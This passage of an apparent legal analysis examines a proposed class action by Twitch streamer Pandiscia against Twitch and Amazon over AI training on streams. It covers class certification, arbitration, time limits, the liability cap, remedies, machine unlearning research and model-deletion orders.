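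Membership also depends on what Amazon trained on, which only Amazon knows. In *Briseno v. ConAgra* (2017), a case about cooking oil, the Ninth Circuit held that plaintiffs do not have to show an easy way to identify class members before certification. Few shoppers keep receipts for cooking oil, but Amazon may have a list of the channels in each dataset. If Amazon kept no such list, or removed channel names when it cut up the recordings, it might be impossible to tell who belongs to the class, including whether Pandiscia does.

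The term "content creators" probably leaves out viewers who only type in chat. This poses a difficulty for the interception theory, which relies heavily on the fact that nobody asked those viewers for consent.

### Deciding consent for millions of people

In two Google cases from the Northern District of California, class certification depended on whether the question of consent could be decided for everyone at once. In *Rodriguez v. Google*, the judge certified a class of about 98 million people in 2024. All of them had turned off the same tracking setting and received much the same disclosures, so a jury could decide for the whole group whether they had agreed to be tracked. In *Calhoun v. Google*, another judge refused in 2025 to certify a class of Chrome users because she thought the court would have to decide for each user whether they had understood and accepted Google's data collection.

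For training before 12 August 2026, Twitch's creators look more like the *Rodriguez* class, because Twitch had told none of them about it and had given them no setting to turn it off. A few may have heard about Minton's 2024 remark, but probably too few to matter. After 12 August, their situations differ more. Some creators read the announcement and left the setting on, some opted out, and others still don't know about the training. The earlier period is therefore better suited to a class action, and it is also the period for which there is some evidence of training.

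A judge can certify a class for an injunction even if individual questions rule out a damages class. The *Calhoun* judge did this in 2022 in *Brown v. Google*, a case about tracking in Chrome's Incognito mode. Google settled in 2024 by agreeing to delete or alter billions of records and change its disclosures. The class received no money, but its members kept the right to sue individually for damages.

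Creators may also want different things from an injunction. Some might, like Minton, be content to leave the setting on, particularly if training improves Twitch's captions. Amazon could argue that Pandiscia, who opted out, does not represent those creators when he asks for models to be withdrawn.

### Different contracts and creators abroad

The content licence had no purpose clause in 2021 and has had two different ones since, so the judge could divide the creators into subclasses by date. Alternatively, Pandiscia could limit the class to claims about training between 27 October 2023 and 11 August 2026. This limit would exclude earlier training, but he has little evidence of any.

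Streamers with separate contracts are harder to include. LG Braunschweig (2024), a German regional court, heard a professional streamer's challenge to the suspension of his account on "T.TV", which the anonymised judgment identifies as the San Francisco subsidiary of Amazon. He had accepted the platform's general terms and a separate monetisation agreement, which entitled him to a share of his channel's income. That agreement had its own arbitration clause for disputes arising from or connected with it. The court held that the clause did not apply because the suspension was not a dispute about his income.

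By the same reasoning, a dispute about AI training falls outside the monetisation agreement. But Pandiscia bases his implied contract partly on creators' participation in revenue sharing, so Twitch could argue that the claim is connected with that agreement. He would be safer relying on the terms that apply to every user.

Creators abroad pose a different problem. In *Mazza v. Honda* (2012), the Ninth Circuit threw out a nationwide class partly because the members' home states had different consumer laws. Pandiscia is less likely to meet the same result because Twitch's terms apply one law to almost everyone. ConductAtlas' *California law and federal law govern all disputes* (2026) quotes the clause from a copy of the terms captured on 11 September 2026. But ConductAtlas also records a clause that sends disputes with consumers in the EU, the rest of the European Economic Area, Britain and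 Switzerland to their local courts.

European judges may disregard the choice of California. LG Braunschweig found the California court clause abusive, even though the streamer was a professional, because the platform could afford to litigate anywhere and hardly any streamer could afford to litigate in California. If European courts also refused to treat an American class judgment as final, Amazon could win in San Francisco and then have to defend against the same claims again in Germany. Limiting the class to creators in the United States would avoid most of this risk.

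### From arbitration to the courts

The case would probably never have reached a judge under Twitch's 2021 terms, which required most users to resolve disputes confidentially before a single private arbitrator in Santa Clara County. The 2022 terms had the same clause. According to PPC Land, the complaint quotes section 19(e) of the current terms, which sends disputes to the federal court for the Northern District of California or a state court in San Francisco County.

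The switch most likely happened between mid-2024 and mid-2025. In January 2024, LG Braunschweig was still dealing with an arbitration clause in the platform's general terms. That June, Labaton was bringing individual arbitration claims against Twitch under a California law that protects customers' right to criticise a business (*Purchased Subscriptions or Bits from Twitch?*, 2024). A year later, a user named Daniel Blitch filed a proposed class action under the same law and demanded a jury (Sportskeeda, 2025).

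Blitch's suit is weak evidence, because people sometimes sue in court despite an arbitration clause and wait to see whether the company objects. The archived copies are also inconclusive. ConductAtlas' *User waives jurisdiction and venue defenses* (2026) quotes a clause from April 2026 in which users accept the authority of "these courts", but other ConductAtlas records of the same copy quote arbitration clauses.

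Twitch would have had a financial reason to drop arbitration. IP & Media Law Updates' *Are Users Bound By Updated Arbitration Agreements?* explains that companies adopted arbitration to make disputes cheaper and avoid class actions. Law firms responded by filing thousands of individual demands at once, and the company can owe a fee for each one. Amazon removed arbitration from its own customer terms in 2021 after receiving about 75,000 demands over its Alexa devices.

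An arbitration clause applies to disputes, so the age of a stream does not decide whether one applies. If a streamer uploaded a video in 2022 and still used Twitch after the switch, the newer clause probably governs, since it covers any dispute "of any sort" between her and Twitch. Twitch could hardly use the *Cobb* rule against retroactive changes to keep arbitration for older claims, because it wrote the newer terms. If the old and new clauses conflict, a judge will probably decide which one applies, because the Supreme Court held that a court must decide that question in a similar dispute, *Coinbase v. Suski* (2024).

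A streamer who left in 2023 is in a weaker position because she never accepted the newer clause, and the disputes section of the 2021 terms remained in force after her contract ended. Twitch could insist on arbitrating with her and others in her position. In *O'Connor v. Uber* (2018), the Ninth Circuit reversed certification of a class of drivers because many of them had to arbitrate. Pandiscia may need to exclude people who left before the clause changed.

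The companies would find it difficult to invoke the old 2021 clause against Pandiscia himself, and doing so would conflict with their copyright argument. The clause exempted disputes over the "alleged unlawful use of copyrights". If Twitch persuaded the judge that his suit was about copyright, he could answer that it belonged in court even under the old terms.

The 2021 terms also barred class actions "in arbitration or in court". It is unclear whether that sentence survived. If it did, Pandiscia has a good reply in *Discover Bank v. Superior Court* (2005), where the California Supreme Court held that such a ban can be unenforceable when a company uses a take-it-or-leave-it contract to deprive many customers of small sums. Federal arbitration law later overrode that rule for arbitration agreements, but Twitch cannot rely on that if it has chosen to litigate in court.

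### Time limits and delayed discovery

In 2021 and 2022 Twitch gave users one year to sue after a claim "accrues", or becomes ripe for a lawsuit. California law normally allows four years for a written contract and two for an implied one. Pandiscia filed on 20 August 2026, so if the clock starts when Amazon uses a recording, the limits leave him with these periods:

| Time limit | Earliest training he could sue over |
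|---|---|
| One year (Twitch's old terms) | 20 August 2025 |
| Two years (implied contract) | 20 August 2024 |
| Four years (written contract, UCL) | 20 August 2022 |

The 2024 prototype is too old for the one-year limit and may be too old for the two-year one. Pandiscia's lawyers therefore invoke delayed discovery, under which the time limit starts only when a plaintiff learns of the wrong or reasonably should have.

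Courts usually apply this rule to injuries and fraud, but California has extended it to secret breaches of contract. In *April Enterprises v. KTTV* (1983), a television station erased the tapes of a children's programme while the production company still had a contractual interest in selling them elsewhere. The appeals court held that the time limit for suing could start after the breach, because the station could break the contract without the production company noticing. A streamer is in much the same position, since nothing on the channel shows that a recording has been copied inside Amazon.

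The one-year clause does not necessarily block this argument, because the year starts when the claim accrues, and delayed discovery can postpone that date. In *Moreno v. Sanchez* (2003), a California appeals court refused to enforce a one-year limit that was stricter than Twitch's because it started on the day of a home inspection, before the buyers could have known about the inspector's mistakes.

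Pandiscia must still explain when and how he found out, and why he couldn't reasonably have found out earlier. A judge is unlikely to blame a hobby streamer for missing Minton's 2024 remark, but a professional who follows industry news might have more trouble explaining the delay. A judge could decide once, for most of the class, what an ordinary creator should have known, so this issue need not prevent certification.

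### How much the $100 cap would matter

The 2021 terms exclude Twitch's liability for damages of every kind, as far as the law permits, and cap its total liability to a user at the greater of $100 and what the user paid to access Twitch in the previous 12 months. ConductAtlas' *Twitch Terms of Service* (2026) quotes the cap from the September 2026 copy, so it remained after the terms were rewritten.

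At $100 each, 3.2 million creators could receive at most $320 million. With the complaint's higher monthly estimate of 6.9 million creators, the maximum would be $690 million. These are upper limits, not estimates of what the case is worth. If Amazon trained a prototype on 10,000 channels, the maximum would be only $1 million.

The cap could be higher for people who spend money on Twitch. Someone with two subscriptions at $5.99 a month each would have paid about $144 over a year. Twitch might answer that she paid to support two streamers, not "for accessing" a service that anyone can watch for free.

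The cap's effect on awards depends on how the court values the recordings. An equal share of a licensing deal like Reddit's would be well below the cap, but if the court used the prices AI companies have paid for unused footage, the cap would remove nearly all of Pandiscia's award.

Section 1668 of California's Civil Code prevents companies from using a contract to escape liability for fraud, wilful injury or breaking the law. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), the California Supreme Court held that under this section a company cannot limit damages for wilful injury, but can generally limit what it owes for a pure breach of contract, even a deliberate one. So the cap probably applies to Pandiscia's contract claims. He has a better chance of avoiding it on his unfair competition claim, where he accuses the companies of breaking the law.

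Amazon's protection is less certain. The damages exclusion in the 2021 terms covers the "Twitch Parties", which include affiliates, but the dollar cap mentions only Twitch. To use the cap, Amazon would have to rely on the definition that makes it part of "Twitch", and would then risk being treated as a party to the contract.

### The kinds of relief

Pandiscia asks for several remedies without naming a sum. They do different things, and each count supports only some of them.

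| Remedy | What it does | Where it fits | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damages | Compensate creators for their loss | Contract counts | Proving a loss, and the cap |
| Restitution | Returns what the companies took, or its value | Unjust enrichment, UCL | Under the UCL, covers only money or property that belonged to the creator |
| Disgorgement | Makes the companies give up their profits | Unjust enrichment | Showing how much profit came from the streams |
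| Injunction | Orders the companies to do something or to stop | Mainly UCL | Showing that the harm will continue |

He also wants a declaration, which is a formal ruling on the parties' rights. A declaration that the old licence did not cover training would not bring anyone money, but other creators and regulators could cite it. If he won on several counts, he could not collect twice for the same loss.

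For a damages class, his lawyers will also need a way to calculate each member's share. In *Comcast v. Behrend* (2013), the Supreme Court rejected a damages model that measured harm from theories the plaintiffs could no longer pursue. Paying members per hour of video used would be fairer than paying equal shares, but would require Amazon's dataset records. The damages model would also have to separate authorised training, such as improving Twitch's own captions, from unauthorised training.

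### What Pandiscia wants deleted

In the unfair competition count, Pandiscia demands that the companies "identify, segregate, and delete" content they obtained unlawfully, The Next Web reports. He also wants them to stop using datasets and models "to the extent derived from such material". If the judge dismisses that count, Pandiscia's lawyers will need another legal basis for the deletion demand.

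Amazon can apply the words "to the extent" to a dataset by removing the Twitch files and keeping the rest. The words are difficult to apply to a model, because it normally has no separate Twitch part that Amazon could remove.

To see why, consider how training changes a model's internal numbers, called weights. In a simple form of training, each step follows this rule:

**new weights = old weights − step size × gradient(old weights, current batch)**

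The gradient is a list of numbers, one for each weight, that shows how to change the weights so that the model makes smaller errors on the current batch of examples. Suppose batch 500 contains one of Pandiscia's LEGO clips. Training on it changes the weights a little, which affects the gradient for batch 501 and every gradient after it. If Amazon later deleted the clip, the weights would stay the same. Subtracting the change made at batch 500 would not remove all of the clip's influence, because every later change depended on it.

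A single creator usually has very little influence on a model. If Amazon cut all of Pandiscia's streams into clips and added them to the short clips in the VidLA collection, they would make up roughly one clip in every 1,800. Removing them would probably make no visible difference to the model, though removing all Twitch content might.

### Retraining and training in separable parts

The surest way to remove the recordings' influence is to delete them from the dataset and train a new model from scratch. The cost depends on the model. Open-Sora 2.0, a video generator released in 2025, cost about $200,000 to train, according to its developers, while Stanford's AI Index estimated that the computing used to train OpenAI's GPT-4 cost about $78 million. Amazon could easily retrain a small prototype, but a large commercial model would cost far more to retrain, and customers might have built products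 on it.

Retraining also does not remove indirect influence. If Amazon had trained a captioning model on Twitch content and used it to describe other videos, a later model trained on those captions would still pick up some influence from the Twitch content.

Developers can make later removal faster by planning for it. In *Machine Unlearning*, Bourtoule and colleagues (2021) divided the training data into separate groups, trained a model on each, and combined the models' predictions by vote. To remove an example, they retrained only the model whose group contained it, starting from a copy saved before the model had seen it. This was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining on a dataset of shopping records, 2.45 times as fast on pictures of house numbers, and only 1.36 times as fast on ImageNet, a harder image test.

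The method works badly when many people want their data removed and that data is scattered at random. With ten shards and 50 streamers, each placed in one random shard, the chance that a particular shard contains none of them is 0.9 to the power of 50, or about 0.5%, so Amazon would have to retrain almost everything. If it had put all its Twitch content in one shard from the beginning, it could remove all of it at once.

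Newer systems apply similar ideas to language models. In *FlexOlmo* (2025), researchers at the Allen Institute for AI had data owners train separate modules, then joined the modules into one model with 37 billion parameters. Its average results were 41% better than those of the module trained on public data alone, and an owner could later withdraw a module without the others being retrained. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov and colleagues (2025) instead steered what a small model learned about biology into particular weights, then erased those weights. Restoring the knowledge took seven times as many training steps as after a standard unlearning method.

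These approaches are useful for future models. There is no sign that Amazon built Nova Reel or the 2024 prototype in separable parts, and it cannot add the separation afterwards.

### How well approximate unlearning works

Approximate unlearning is meant to make a finished model behave as if it had never been trained on certain data. A simple method is to train the model to do worse on the unwanted material while also training it on other material to preserve its general abilities. This can take far less computation than retraining, but experiments show that the information often remains in the model.

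In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested language models after unlearning, which is meant to remove the influence of selected texts. With unlearning methods designed to preserve the models' other abilities, the models retained 21% of the unwanted knowledge on average. After the researchers rounded the weights to four-bit numbers, a common way to make a model cheaper to run, the figure rose to 83%. Unlearning had changed the weights so little that rounding them often gave the same values as rounding the original weights.

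Further training can also bring the knowledge back. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that leading unlearning methods could be undone within 16 training steps, a tiny fraction of the training a large model receives.

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee et al., 2025) describes a more durable method, which applies ordinary unlearning and then trains a partly scrambled copy of the model to imitate the result. On small language and arithmetic tasks, the copy resisted relearning about as well as a model retrained without the unwanted data. The method needed 60% to 80% of the computing that full retraining would have taken, so Amazon might save little by choosing it.

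All these experiments used language models, and the results may differ for video. They also test whether a model retains specific information, such as the contents of a book. Amazon would have gained mostly general abilities from Twitch, such as better processing of speech over game noise, and it's hard to design a test that shows a model has lost those. A judge who ordered unlearning would need to define success in advance and probably appoint an expert to check it, because the finished weights alone do not prove which data shaped them.

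### Orders to delete models

US regulators have several times required companies to destroy models. The closest example is the Federal Trade Commission's 2021 settlement with Everalbum, which made the photo storage app Ever. The commission alleged that Everalbum had turned face recognition on by default for most users and had used their photos to develop technology it sold to other businesses. Everalbum had to delete the face recognition models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos or videos, along with some of the underlying data.

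Amazon's subsidiary Ring, which makes doorbell cameras, accepted a similar order in 2023. The Federal Trade Commission said Ring had let staff and contractors view customers' private videos and used videos to train algorithms without consent. Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million and delete the models and algorithms derived from videos it had unlawfully reviewed. The order makes it difficult for Amazon to argue that deleting a model is an unheard-of remedy.

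But the companies agreed to these orders, so no judge had to decide at a contested trial whether deletion was justified. A government agency enforcing consumer protection law also has powers that a private plaintiff lacks. Pandiscia would have to meet the usual federal test for a permanent injunction, from *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), by showing that he faces irreparable harm, that money would not be enough, that the hardship to him outweighs the hardship to the companies, and that the order would not harm the public interest.

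The hardship test favours Amazon if a model served many customers and Twitch supplied a small part of its data, and favours Pandiscia if the model is an old prototype that nobody uses, though deleting a prototype would achieve less. The same is true of Nova Reel, which Amazon has retired. Ordering Amazon to delete it would matter mainly if Amazon had reused its weights or outputs in later models. Deleting datasets would be much easier to justify because it would be a small burden on Amazon and would prevent further training on them.

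Under Section 503 of the Copyright Act, a copyright owner can ask a court to order the destruction of infringing copies, but Pandiscia has no copyright claim. Asking for that remedy under state law could also help Amazon argue that the whole suit is about copying.

Anthropic's settlement with authors, the largest copyright settlement over AI training, required it to destroy the pirated book files it had downloaded and its copies of them, but not to destroy or retrain Claude. The terms matched Alsup's ruling, which had gone against Anthropic only on the pirated copies. Pandiscia objects to the training itself, so destroying Amazon's stored recordings would give him only part of what he wants.

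Warner Music obtained more in its November 2025 settlement with Suno, a company whose models generate songs. Suno agreed to introduce new models trained on licensed music in 2026 and retire its existing ones. Warner had a large catalogue of registered recordings and could offer Suno a licence for the new models. Twitch's creators have few registered copyrights and no organisation that can license their streams together.
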